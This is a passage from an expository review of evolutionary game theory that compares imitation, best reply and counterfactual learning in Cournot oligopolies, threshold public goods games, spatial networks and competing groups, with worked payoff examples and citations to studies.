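| 50 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |

In the first row, expanding is profitable and both rules lead firms to do it, so neither rule protects the cartel. In the other two rows, expanding lowers the firm's own profit but lowers its rival's even more. Imitators copy the move each time, until both firms produce 60, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything. They cannot easily undo the expansion. If one firm returns to 50, the price rises to 10 and both firms are better off, but the firm that cut its output earns 500 while its rival earns 600, so it copies its rival and returns to 60.

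The reason is the same as in the public goods game. All firms receive the same price, just as all players receive the same share of the pot. If the firms also have the same unit cost, the difference between two firms' profits is the difference in their outputs multiplied by the margin between price and unit cost. As long as that margin is positive, an imitator will see the larger producer earning more, regardless of the price level.

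Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved a general version for any number of identical firms. Each period, firms copy the output that earned the most in the previous period, but occasionally a firm picks an output at random. As random choices become rarer, the firms come to spend nearly all their time in the *Walrasian* outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, as it would if every firm took the price as given. This happens even with two firms, whereas in the Nash equilibrium of a Cournot market the price gets close to that cost only when there are many firms.

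The proof counts random choices, or "mistakes". Suppose all firms produce the same amount, and one switches by mistake to the Walrasian output. It then earns more than the others, and they may all copy it. A single mistake can move the market to the Walrasian outcome from any other common output, but it cannot move the market away from that outcome, because a firm that leaves the Walrasian output earns less than those that keep it.

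Customers benefit from a low price, but in other games with the same structure, nobody benefits. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the theorem to other games, including the use of a common resource and contests in which players spend money to win a prize. When fishers share a lake, for example, a boat that fishes more leaves less for everyone but still has the largest catch. If the others copy it, they can end up overfishing more than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

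As in the public goods game, the outcome changes if imitators look outside their own group. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) studies nine players who are randomly divided into three markets each round. Each player keeps one of three roles throughout, and every market contains one player in each role. If players see only their direct competitors' results, imitation leads to the Walrasian outcome. If they see only the results of players in the same role in other markets, it leads to the Nash equilibrium. If they see both, several outcomes from the Nash equilibrium upwards can persist.

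The two-firm example shows why. A firm that moves from 40 to 50 earns more than its direct competitor but less than the 1,600 that a firm in an undisturbed market earns, so observers in other markets have no reason to copy it. These results hold whether players always copy the best action they have seen or do so only some of the time, provided they never switch to an action that did worse than their own. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler conclude that whom one imitates matters more than how. In their laboratory markets, average profits followed the predicted order.

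Memory has a similar effect. A firm that remembers earning 1,600 at an output of 40 has some reason not to copy a rival that earns 1,500 at 50. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) cites a result by Carlos Alós-Ferrer that imitators who remember more than one period end up between the Nash equilibrium and the Walrasian outcome.

### Firms with unequal costs

When firms are identical, imitation leads to the same outcome as if each firm tried to maximise its lead over the others. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, point out that this no longer holds when costs differ. They give one firm a small advantage in fixed costs, which do not depend on output. The advantage affects which firm the others copy, but not which output would maximise a firm's lead.

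Suppose two firms have driven the price to zero by producing 60 each, and one of them receives a fixed bonus of 50. If this firm cuts its output to 59, the price rises to 1. It earns 59 from sales plus the bonus, 109 in total, while its rival earns 60. The rival does not know about the bonus, so it concludes that producing 59 is better and copies the cut. Without the bonus, the first firm would have earned 59 to its rival's 60, and the rival would not have copied it.

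In this way, the favoured firm can lead its rival to cut output one unit at a time until each produces 35, below the Nash equilibrium of 40, and earns 1,750 from sales. The process stops there because the price is by then so high that selling one unit less costs the favoured firm more than its bonus. With smaller steps it could go further, since each cut would cost it less. But the firms do not settle at a low output either, because increases in output can still spread as before.

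Apesteguia and colleagues prove that any cost advantage, however small, overturns the Walrasian prediction if firms can adjust their output finely enough. Every output level common to all firms then occurs some fraction of the time in the long run. The published version, *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010), states the result for cost differences in general.

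The effect appeared within 60 rounds in simulations with three firms. A cost advantage for one firm raised average profits, not counting the bonus, by 35 per cent when firms experimented a fifth of the time and by 38 per cent when they experimented a tenth of the time. But people in the laboratory competed just as fiercely with the cost difference as without it.

Profits are higher in the model because the rival mistakenly attributes the favoured firm's success to its output rather than its costs, which happens to offset the harm that imitation does elsewhere. In the three-player example of the previous section, the same kind of mistake led the most productive contributor to stop contributing. Differences between agents therefore make the outcome of imitation harder to predict, but do not reliably push it towards or away from cooperation.

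### When firms can change their rule

Firms may keep imitating even if imitation leaves everyone worse off, because imitators earn more than firms that play a best reply in the same market. Suppose that an imitator has tried an output of 50, and that its rival always plays a best reply. The best reply to 50 is 35. The price is then 35, so the imitator earns 1,750 and its rival 1,225. The imitator stays at 50 because it sees nobody earning more, and the rival stays at 35 because it cannot do better with any other output.

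Schipper proves that, when each firm's rule is fixed, imitators are better off in the long run than firms that play a best reply to their competitors' current output. A best-reply firm cuts its output when a competitor produces aggressively, and the imitator benefits. Schipper concludes that imitation would drive out best reply if the more profitable rule spread.

Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, tested this by letting firms change their rule as well as their output. Each firm uses either imitation or best reply and occasionally reviews that rule. When it does, it compares the average profit each firm has earned since that firm last reviewed its own rule, up to a maximum number of periods, and may adopt the rule of the firm with the highest average. Firms therefore choose their rule by imitation, even when the rule they adopt is best reply. A firm can switch to a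 rule that no other firm is using, but only by mistake.

All firms eventually use the same rule, but it need not be imitation. If mistakes in choosing a rule are rarer than mistakes in choosing an output, two outcomes persist in the long run. In one, all firms play a best reply and produce the Nash output. In the other, all firms imitate and produce the Walrasian output.

An example from the paper shows how best reply can take over. Four firms face a price of 90 minus total output, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2. The Walrasian output is 18 per firm, at which each earns 162. The Nash output is 15 per firm, at which each earns 337.5. Joint profit is highest at 10 per firm, at which each earns 450.

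Suppose all four firms imitate and produce 18, and one of them switches to best reply by mistake. It cuts its output to 12 and earns 216. The price rises from 18 to 24, so the three imitators earn 270 each, more than the firm that switched. But they have a long history of low profits. If they earned 162 in each of the previous nine periods, their average is now about 173, while the new best replier's average is 216. When the other firms review their rules, they may therefore switch to best reply. Once all have switched, their outputs converge to 15.

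Unlike this route, a second one does not rely on comparing profits from different periods. A firm may switch to best reply without immediately changing its output. All firms then earn the same, and the others may adopt the new rule simply because it has done no worse than their own.

The market can return to imitation in just as few steps. When all firms play a best reply and produce 15, a firm that switches to imitation by mistake sees only firms producing 15, so it keeps producing 15 too. It earns the same as the others, so they may also adopt imitation. The market is then vulnerable to spite again. If one firm tries 18, it earns 324 while the others earn 292.5, and they copy it although every firm earned more before.

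If the two kinds of mistakes are equally frequent, many more outcomes persist. In the four-firm example, the firms may all be imitators producing the same output, which can be any whole number from 0 to 60, including the joint optimum of 10, so there is almost no prediction about output. With two firms, the range is narrower, and the common output cannot fall below the Nash level.

Ding and colleagues' method identifies the outcomes that survive as mistakes become very rare. It does not give the share of time that firms spend in each outcome, so the result does not show whether best reply or imitation would be more common. But the result refutes the idea that imitation must win because imitators earn more than best repliers in the same market.

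## Threshold games and populations that mix the two rules

In the linear public goods game, a contribution is worth the same to the contributor whatever the others do. But many joint projects produce nothing until enough people take part. In a *threshold game*, the pot is multiplied by r and shared among all N group members as before, but only if at least M of them contribute. Otherwise the contributions are lost. Theorists call this the N-person stag hunt. With M = 1, it is the linear public goods game.

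Pereira and Santos study groups of six with a threshold of three, a return factor of 5.5 and a contribution of 1. The table gives one player's net payoff.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.58 | 4.50 |
| **Does not contribute** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 3.67 | 4.58 |

Contributing pays only if exactly two others contribute, since the player then brings the group to the threshold and nets 1.75 instead of nothing. If fewer than two others contribute, the money is wasted, and if more than two do, the group succeeds anyway and the player gets back only 92 cents of each dollar. A single group therefore has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which exactly three members do.

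### The tipping point

Pereira and Santos draw these groups at random from their population of 50, so the incentive to contribute depends on average payoffs. Contributing lowers a player's average payoff when contributors are rare, because most groups miss the threshold, and also when they are very common, because most groups succeed without the player's help. By the model's formulas, a defector gains by switching to contributing only if between 15 and 38 of the other 49 agents contribute.

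This creates a *tipping point*. If there are fewer contributors than this, they tend to disappear, and if there are more, the population tends to move to a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. The linear game has no tipping point because it is additive.

The tipping point depends on the update rule. Pereira and Santos use a selection intensity of β = 5 for both rules and a mutation rate of 0.01. With these settings, the number of contributors tends to grow once it reaches 17 among imitators, but only 12 among counterfactual learners.

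This difference has two causes. Imitators need more than 15 because some of their role models come from their own group, where free-riders always earn more. Counterfactual learners need fewer than 15 because their decisions are noisy. With 12 contributors in the population, a defector still loses 0.18 on average by contributing, so each defector that revises will probably keep defecting. But there are 38 defectors, so more of them switch by mistake than contributors correctly stop.

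### A small share of counterfactual learning

In the long run, the imitators in Pereira and Santos's model spend most of their time with few contributors, whereas the counterfactual learners spend most of their time in the stable mixture above the tipping point.

Pereira and Santos then let every agent use both rules, choosing counterfactual updating with a fixed probability each time it revises its strategy. Even a small probability brought the whole population to a high level of cooperation. They suggest that a few artificial agents that reason counterfactually could have the same effect among people who imitate. The model doesn't test this, because none of its agents uses the counterfactual rule all the time.

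In some stag hunts, a small share is not enough. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mixes naive learners with agents that account for how their own behaviour changes what others learn. With one set of payoffs, more than 86 per cent of the population had to be of the second type before everyone reached the better equilibrium, but with slightly different payoffs, none were needed. The comparison is loose because neither type is quite an imitator or a counterfactual learner, but the study shows how sensitive such thresholds can be to payoffs.

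Pereira and Santos also report that without a threshold (M = 1), the two rules gave equivalent results, with defection dominant under both. This cannot be true for every return factor. At β = 5 and a return factor of 2, the results are similar, with imitators contributing about 1 per cent of the time and counterfactual learners about 4 per cent. But at the return factor of 5.5 used in the threshold game, the formula for additive games gives 40 per cent for counterfactual learners, while imitators stay below 3 per cent. Contributing then costs a player only 8 cents net, so counterfactual learners often do it by mistake.

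### Reasoning or random exploration

Noise might also explain the result in the threshold game. We can check this with a population stuck below the tipping point, with 10 contributors and 40 defectors. The next table gives the chances for a single revision at β = 5, without mutation.

| With 10 contributors out of 50 | Imitation | Counterfactual updating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of one more contributor | 1.3% | 11.3% |
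| Chance of one fewer | 15.1% | 18.1% |

A defecting imitator can switch to contributing only if it meets a contributor, and a defector meets a contributor in 16 per cent of revisions. It must then copy that contributor, even though the contributor earns less. A counterfactual learner can switch without meeting anyone, provided it is a defector, as 80 per cent of agents are, and misjudges the payoffs. Imitators switch even less often when nearly all agents contribute or nearly all defect, because almost everyone they meet acts as they do.

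At this point, however, counterfactual learners move towards contributing only by mistake, because a defector would lose 0.36 on average by contributing. Without noise, the 11.3 per cent would be zero.

Tossing a coin would do even better here than counterfactual updating. If nine revisions in ten use imitation and the tenth uses a coin toss, the chance of gaining a contributor is 5.2 per cent and the chance of losing one is 14.5 per cent. If the tenth uses counterfactual updating instead, the chances are 2.3 and 15.4 per cent.

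Reasoning begins to help once there are enough contributors. With 25 contributors, a defector gains 0.35 on average by contributing, and a counterfactual learner switches with probability 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a coin-tosser. In this model, then, random exploration brings the population to the tipping point, after which reasoning increases cooperation further.

Exploration depends heavily on β. In a population where everyone defects, a counterfactual learner that would lose 1 by contributing does so with probability 0.27 at β = 1, but only 0.007 at β = 5. The probability at β = 5 is lower than the mutation rate in Pereira and Santos's model, so the first few contributors in that model come mostly from mutation.

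Fernandes (2021), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation under Different Learning Rules*, varied this noise in a two-player stag hunt where half of all revisions used imitation at β = 5 and half used counterfactual updating. When β for counterfactual updating was 1, the population had a single stable mixture and no tipping point. The tipping point returned as Fernandes raised that β to 25.

Fernandes chose the low β for counterfactual learners to balance the two rules, because these learners can revise without meeting anyone and would otherwise dominate the dynamics. But a lower β makes their revisions more random without making them less frequent, so a comparison between imitators at β = 5 and counterfactual learners at β = 1 is partly a comparison of how randomly they revise.

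### Exploration without mistakes

Agents can explore by making mistakes, but when a game has many actions, they can also explore by considering alternatives very different from their current action. Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, study one such game, in which two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other player receives the lower claim minus 2.

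Each player therefore does best by claiming 1 less than the other. If they keep undercutting each other, they both end up claiming 2, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet people in experiments usually make high claims when the bonus is small.

Counterfactual learners did the same in the model. Their claims fluctuated near the top of the range at β = 1 and across the whole range at β = 0.1. High claims thus depended on players responding strongly to payoffs, the opposite of what one would expect if they came from mistakes.

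This happens because players consider alternative claims at random. Suppose a player claims 20 and its partner claims 90, so the player earns 22. Every claim above 20 would earn it more, and every claim below 20 would earn it less, so it will probably move up, often by a lot. The best reply is to undercut the partner by exactly 1 and claim 89, but this is rare because the player has only a 1 in 98 chance of considering that number.

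Some noise is still necessary if both players start at 2. Any other claim would then earn a player 0 instead of 2, so a noise-free learner would never move. At β = 1, a learner accepts such a loss with probability 0.12.

Ramírez and colleagues also modelled populations in which successful claims spread, as they do under imitation. Without mutation, the lowest claim took over. High claims became common only when mutation was frequent, and in one of the two models mutations also had to be large. In that model, stronger selection made high claims less likely because it removed the variety that mutation had created. Counterfactual learners kept considering the full range of claims no matter how strongly they responded to payoffs.

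This route to cooperation is not available in the prisoner's dilemma or in a two-action threshold game, because each player has only one alternative to consider.

### When less noise means less cooperation

For two counterfactual learners with the same β, the effect of noise follows from a short formula. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, show that the long-run probability of mutual cooperation is

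e^(Aβ) / (2 + e^(Aβ) + e^(Bβ)).

Here A is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting, and B is what it gains by defecting against a defector instead of cooperating. In the first section's stag hunt, A is 1 and B is 3. The hunters both go for the stag 25 per cent of the time at β = 0, 11 per cent at β = 1 and 2 per cent at β = 2. More accurate reasoning therefore hurts them, though it would help if A were larger than B.

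Couto, Santos and Hilbe also let β itself evolve, with higher-earning learners leaving more offspring. In most prisoner's dilemmas, β kept rising and average payoffs fell as players became better at defecting. In some stag hunts where defection was the safer choice, the population split into low-β players, who acted almost at random, and high-β players, who mostly played a best reply to their partner. When a low-β player happened to cooperate, a high-β partner did too, so the pair sometimes reached mutual cooperation and often avoided a mismatch. The split raised average payoffs. Three-player public goods games produced the same range of outcomes, including such splits.

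These results show that noise can be useful in the threshold game. A population can benefit from having some agents that try unprofitable actions and others that recognise when those actions have become profitable. Imitators and counterfactual learners could fill these two roles, but so could two kinds of counterfactual learner.

Less noise in counterfactual updating favours cooperation if players can safely refuse a bad partner. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, opting out for a small fixed payoff. Each player has only some of the three actions and chooses among them by counterfactual updating. Over a longer period, sets of actions with higher payoffs spread through the population. When the benefit of cooperation was high enough, low noise favoured players who could cooperate or opt out but could not defect.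 These players learned to cooperate with each other and to opt out when they met a defector.

### When more counterfactual learning does harm

Fernandes, Santos and Paiva (2024), in *Counterfactual Thinking in Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation*, asked what happens as counterfactual updating becomes more common. They again used a population of 50, but with groups of ten, a threshold of six and a return factor of 8.5. Imitators had a β of 5 and counterfactual learners a β of 1.

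As in the earlier study, a small share of counterfactual updating raised cooperation sharply, but increasing the share beyond a certain point lowered cooperation. The proportion of groups that reached the threshold then fell far more steeply than the average number of contributors, which declined gently.

According to the formulas of Fernandes and colleagues, imitators alone rarely get past the tipping point, but if they do, they settle at about 37 contributors out of 50, and 93 per cent of groups then reach the threshold. A population that uses only counterfactual updating settles at about 33 contributors, and 80 per cent of groups reach the threshold. These results suggest why a little counterfactual updating gets the population over the tipping point, while a lot of it pulls the population below the level that imitators would sustain. At β = 5, counterfactual learners would settle at about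 38 contributors, slightly above the imitators, so the decline seems to come from the noise setting rather than from counterfactual reasoning itself.

Fernandes and colleagues then varied the return factor from 1 to 15, with groups of ten and a threshold of five. The effect of counterfactual updating on the proportion of successful groups fell into three ranges:

| Return factor | Effect of more counterfactual updating |
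|---|---|
| Below 5 (r < M) | Helps, and helps more as its share grows |
| Between 5 and 10 (M < r < N) | Near 5, the same as below 5; near 10, a steep rise followed by a decline |
| Above 10 (r > N) | Mostly harmful |

In the lowest range, imitators almost never reach the threshold, so any source of contributions is an improvement. But the contributions are again mistakes. With a return factor of 3, counterfactual learners at β = 1 settle at about 37 per cent contributors, even though contributing lowers a player's average payoff whatever the mix in the population. Pereira and Santos use groups of six and a return factor of 5.5. That factor is just below the group size, in the part of the middle range where a small share of counterfactual updating has the largest effect.

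### Why the harm above N is no contradiction

In the previous section, counterfactual learners passed one half once r exceeded N and imitators could not. That limit on imitators applies here only if the whole population plays as one group, so the harm at high return factors does not contradict the earlier result.

In a population of 50 with groups of ten, most role models come from other groups. When nearly everyone contributes, practically every group reaches the threshold, so the condition for the linear game applies. Imitation then favours contributing if the return factor exceeds 12.25 (10 × 49/40), and counterfactual updating favours it if the factor exceeds 10. Between these values, imitators lean slightly towards free-riding when contributors are very common, but they can still settle at a mixture in which nearly all groups succeed. Imitators therefore face no barrier to success that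 counterfactual learners could escape. *Dying to cooperate* describes a similar contrast in earlier work on the N-person stag hunt, where the direction of selection could reverse when the population was only as large as the group.

The remaining difference between the rules is noise. Suppose the return factor is 15 and everyone contributes. An agent that stops contributing loses 0.5, but a counterfactual learner at β = 1 still stops with probability 0.38. At β = 5, the probability would be 0.08. An imitator would stop only through mutation, because there is no defector to copy. Imitators are also stuck when everyone defects, because there is no contributor to copy.

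### Separate populations of imitators and counterfactual learners

In the mixed populations described so far, each agent used both rules. Fernandes and colleagues also divided 100 agents into two subpopulations, each with one fixed rule, this time with a β of 5 for both. Members of both subpopulations played together in groups of ten. A parameter called *homophily* determined how readily imitators copied members of the other subpopulation, ranging from zero, where they could copy anyone, to one, where they copied only other imitators.

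When the return factor equalled the group size, the whole population cooperated most when imitators outnumbered counterfactual learners. The counterfactual learners, however, contributed most when there were few imitators. A minority of counterfactual learners can therefore raise cooperation in the population without cooperating much themselves.

Homophily widened the gap in cooperation between imitators and counterfactual learners. With 50 agents of each kind and a return factor of 9.5, the most likely outcome moved towards full cooperation among imitators as homophily rose, while cooperation among counterfactual learners fell slightly. The proportion of successful groups rose a little.

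The payoffs are a plausible explanation. When a group is already past the threshold, a contributor gets back 95 cents of each dollar contributed. Counterfactual learners are then almost indifferent between contributing and defecting, so even at β = 5 they switch between the two nearly at random. Imitators who copy only one another do not pick up this switching, and once most of them contribute, they have few defectors to copy.

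Fernandes had found a similar division in a collective-risk game, in which players whose group misses the threshold may lose the money they kept. When the risk of loss was low, imitators contributed most in a population of 90 imitators and 10 counterfactual learners, the mixture in which counterfactual learners contributed least. When the loss was certain, imitators cooperated most in a more even mixture. Fernandes and colleagues caution that their own two-population results come from games with return factors close to the group size and may not hold in other coordination games.

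## Networks and competing groups, where copying can protect cooperation

In a single public goods game, a defector always earns more than the cooperators who share its pot. On a network, each player interacts only with its neighbours, and two adjacent players may have different neighbours. Cooperators who sit together benefit from each other, so they can earn more than the defectors next to them. Defectors who learn by imitation may then copy the cooperators.

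### How a cluster of cooperators spreads

May's *Necessity and Chance* describes a model that he and Martin Nowak published in 1992. Each player occupies one square of a large grid, plays a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. All players then revise their actions at once, each adopting the action of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. This rule, *copying the best*, involves no chance.

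In the version in Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Suppose b = 1.5 and a straight border separates a large block of cooperators from a large block of defectors.

| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Payoff from the other action | Highest-earning neighbour |
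|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 8 | 8 | 12 | Cooperator with 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Cooperator with 8 |
| Defector at the border | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | Cooperator with 5 |

A defector at the border sees a cooperator earning more and copies it, so the block of cooperators grows by one row. The cooperators at the border keep cooperating because the players behind them earn 8.

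Noise-free counterfactual learners would all defect in these positions. The defector at the border earns 4.5 but would earn 3 if it cooperated, because switching would not give it the neighbours that make the cooperators successful. An imitator wrongly attributes the cooperators' success to their action alone, and this error lets cooperation spread.

Cooperators need a cluster to start from. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears in the next round. In a block of four, each cooperator earns 3, while the defectors along its sides earn 2b, so the block grows if b is below 1.5.

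Defectors, by contrast, can lose their advantage when others copy them. With b = 1.1, a lone defector among cooperators earns 8.8, and all eight neighbours copy it. But the nine defectors now have mostly each other as neighbours, and none earns more than 5.5. Eight of them see a cooperator who earns more, so they switch back to cooperating.

According to Nowak, cooperators dominate the grid if b is below 1.6, and defectors take over if it is above about 1.67. Between these values, clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break up, and about 30 per cent of players cooperate at any time. In the version May describes, each player also plays against itself. The range is then between 1.8 and 2, and about 32 per cent of players cooperate.

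### When the benefit exceeds the cost times the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a condition for a rule that involves chance. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours to receive b. At each step, a random player gives up its action and takes over a neighbour's, and neighbours with higher fitness are more likely to be copied. Biologists call this "death–birth" updating. If payoffs have only a small effect on fitness and the population is large, the rule favours cooperation when

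b/c > k.

"Favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if players copied at random, even if it is still unlikely to succeed.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Consider a cooperator and a defector who are both neighbours of the player that is about to copy someone. Each has k − 1 other neighbours.
2. Because actions spread between neighbours, cooperators tend to sit next to cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has.
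3. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but pays ck. It is ahead if b is greater than ck.

Suppose a player is about to copy one of two neighbours, a cooperator or a defector. Every player has four neighbours, and a cooperator helps all of its neighbours at a cost of 1 each. The two receive the same amount from the player who is about to copy, so the payoffs here leave it out. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator has two cooperators and the defector has one. If the benefit of being helped is 5, the cooperator gets 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and the defector gets 5. If the benefit is 3, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 3.

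Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 500 players and found that the condition also holds approximately when players have different numbers of neighbours, if k is the average number. The fit was worse when these numbers varied widely. For networks made up of communities whose members have different numbers of neighbours from those in other communities, *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* derives a similar condition from a weighted average. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replace k with an "effective degree" that allows for ties of unequal strength, so someone with many acquaintances but few close ties may have a small effective number of neighbours.

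### Small changes to the copying rule

Small differences in how players copy change the condition considerably. The table gives the condition for players with four neighbours when payoffs have little effect on decisions.

| Copying rule | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed |
|---|---|
| A random player copies a neighbour, in proportion to the neighbours' fitness | Above 4 |
| The same, but the player may also keep its own action, in proportion to its own fitness | Above 6 |
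| A player chosen in proportion to fitness passes its action to a random neighbour ("birth–death") | No ratio is enough |
| Fermi rule | No ratio is enough |

In the second row, the general condition is b/c > k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain that defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, so the defectors are more likely to keep their own action.

Under the birth–death rule, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. In the example above, the cooperator has two cooperating neighbours. The defector now has two as well, because the competing cooperator is one of them. Both receive 2b, but only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating. As in a shared pot, the defector benefits from the cooperator it competes with.

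The Fermi rule, the main imitation rule so far, also compares two neighbours. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) finds that such pairwise comparisons cannot favour cooperation on any network when selection is weak. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is negative, which only spiteful behaviour could satisfy. Stronger selection can help cooperators somewhat, but even at β = 2, defectors dominated most prisoner's dilemmas in the grid simulations of *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare* (Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues, 2011).

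*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) compared copying the best with a milder rule across many two-player games. Under the milder rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Networks raised cooperation in the stag hunt under both rules, especially when a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. But in the prisoner's dilemma, networks made a significant difference only if players copied the best. In snowdrift games, networks generally reduced cooperation.

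May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexisted on irregular grids, when chance affected who was copied, and when players updated their strategies one at a time. However, this prisoner's dilemma is unusually mild, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than a defector who meets another defector. If cooperators in the grid example lost 0.5 for each defecting neighbour, those at the border would earn 3.5 instead of 5. The defectors opposite them would still earn 4.5, so they would no longer copy the cooperators.

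Cooperation also depends on whom individuals copy. *Spatially correlated heterogeneous aspirations to enhance network reciprocity* cites work by Matjaž Perc and Zhen Wang showing that cooperation on networks increases if imitators aim to copy their fittest neighbours. Aiming for the fittest moves a pairwise imitation rule closer to copying the best neighbour.

### The same networks without copying

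A counterfactual learner in the game of Ohtsuki and colleagues would always gain ck by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. The game is therefore additive, and the earlier formula gives a long-run cooperation rate of

1 / (1 + e^(βck)).

With four neighbours, a cost of 1 and β = 1, the cooperation rate is 1.8 per cent. This rate depends on the number of neighbours but not on how the network connects them. In the long run, the players' actions are also independent of each other, so cooperators cluster only by chance.

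Roca and colleagues tested noise-free best reply on grids and several kinds of random networks. When half the players cooperated at the start, the outcome was practically the same as if every player had played with every other.

In the stag hunt, however, clusters can help players who use best reply. In one example from Roca and colleagues, two stag hunters get 1 each, and two hare hunters get nothing. If only one player hunts stag, that player gets −0.6 and the other gets 0.2. If everyone plays with everyone, hunting stag is better only when more than 43 per cent of the others do. A population that starts with a third of its members hunting stag therefore ends up hunting hare.

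On a grid with eight neighbours, the same starting share can lead everyone to hunt stag. Most isolated stag hunters switch to hare, but a few dense clusters survive. A hare hunter at a straight border has three neighbours who hunt stag. It would get 0 from hunting stag and gets 0.6 from hunting hare, so it does not switch. If the border has a kink, the hare hunter there has four such neighbours. It would get 1.6 from stag and gets 0.8 from hare, so it switches. This moves the kink along by one square, so the next hare hunter now has four neighbours who hunt stag.

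This works only if hunting stag is risk-dominant, which it is not in the first section's stag hunt. A hunter at a kink would get 16 from stag and 24 from hare, so the kink would move the other way and hare hunting would spread. Clusters can help counterfactual learners coordinate, but they can also spread the worse equilibrium.

Having few neighbours does not necessarily help under best reply either. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) studies pairs of players facing a job worth b to each of them. The job costs 2, which two cooperators split equally and a lone cooperator pays in full. A player can also secure the benefit only for itself, at a cost between 1 and 2.

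Takesue finds that cooperation generally survives if it is the best option for a player with just one cooperating neighbour. With four neighbours, such a player earns 4b − 7 by cooperating, b by defecting and 4 times (b minus the solo cost) by working alone. The same comparison gives these thresholds for other numbers of neighbours:

| Neighbours | Benefit must exceed | Solo cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|
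| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

With fewer neighbours, cooperation can compete with a lower-cost solo option, but only if the benefit is larger. The thresholds matched simulations on grids, except with four neighbours and b above 3, when cooperation can survive at lower solo costs than the thresholds predict. In earlier work cited by Takesue, networks widened the range of payoffs under which cooperators survived among imitators.

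Zhou and colleagues prove that under aspiration rules with weak selection, cooperation becomes more common than defection on any network exactly when it earns a higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This is because players under weak selection hardly respond to payoffs, so they switch actions almost independently of each other. Cooperators and defectors then have the same mix of neighbours, as they would in a population without a network.

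In the game of Ohtsuki and colleagues, such a partner gives a cooperator b/2 − c and a defector b/2 on average, so defection prevails however large b is. This holds even if players have different targets, but not if a player's target depends on the action. If defectors' targets exceed cooperators' by more than c, defectors are dissatisfied often enough for cooperation to prevail.

When agents learn from their own experience, having more neighbours can help cooperation. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2024), 100 agents play a mixture of one-off and repeated prisoner's dilemmas and become more likely to repeat whatever earned them more. Agents with more neighbours switched to cooperation at a lower share of repeated games, and those with two neighbours mostly cooperated only when more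 than half the games were repeated. In an earlier model that differed only in using imitation, having fewer neighbours helped. Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open. One possibility is that agents with few neighbours seldom try both actions in the same round, which they must do to compare them under their learning rule.

### Competition between groups

Separate groups can protect cooperators in much the same way as clusters. Suppose players contribute 1 each to public goods games in groups of N. Let a be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's fellow members minus the share among a defector's fellow members. On average, a cooperator then earns more than a defector by

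(r/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × a) − 1.

If groups form at random in a very large population, a is zero and the formula gives r/N − 1. If all members of each group act alike, a is 1 and cooperators earn r − 1 more than defectors. With four players and a return factor of 2, cooperators earn more when a exceeds one third. A counterfactual learner would still lose 0.5 by contributing, because switching does not change who else is in its group.

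Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance. But if the groups re-form at random every round, chance also puts defectors among cooperators, and a stays near zero. Copying within groups makes their members alike, but the groups have to last long enough for this to happen.

Even then, a successful group may be hard to copy. Suppose there are many lasting groups of four, with a return factor of 2, whose members use the Fermi rule with β = 1. They copy within their own group and only very rarely look outside it, so nearly every group is either all-cooperative or all-defecting. If a defector earning 0 looks at a member of a cooperative group earning 1, it copies that member with probability 0.73. But it is then the only cooperator in its own group, and cooperation spreads to the other three with probability 0.03, so the chance of both steps is 2 per cent.

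In the opposite direction, a cooperator copies an outside defector with probability 0.27, and defection then spreads through its group with probability 0.64. The probability of both steps is 0.17, so defection spreads much more easily. In general, cooperation has the advantage in this model only if r exceeds N, as when imitators choose role models from a very large population.

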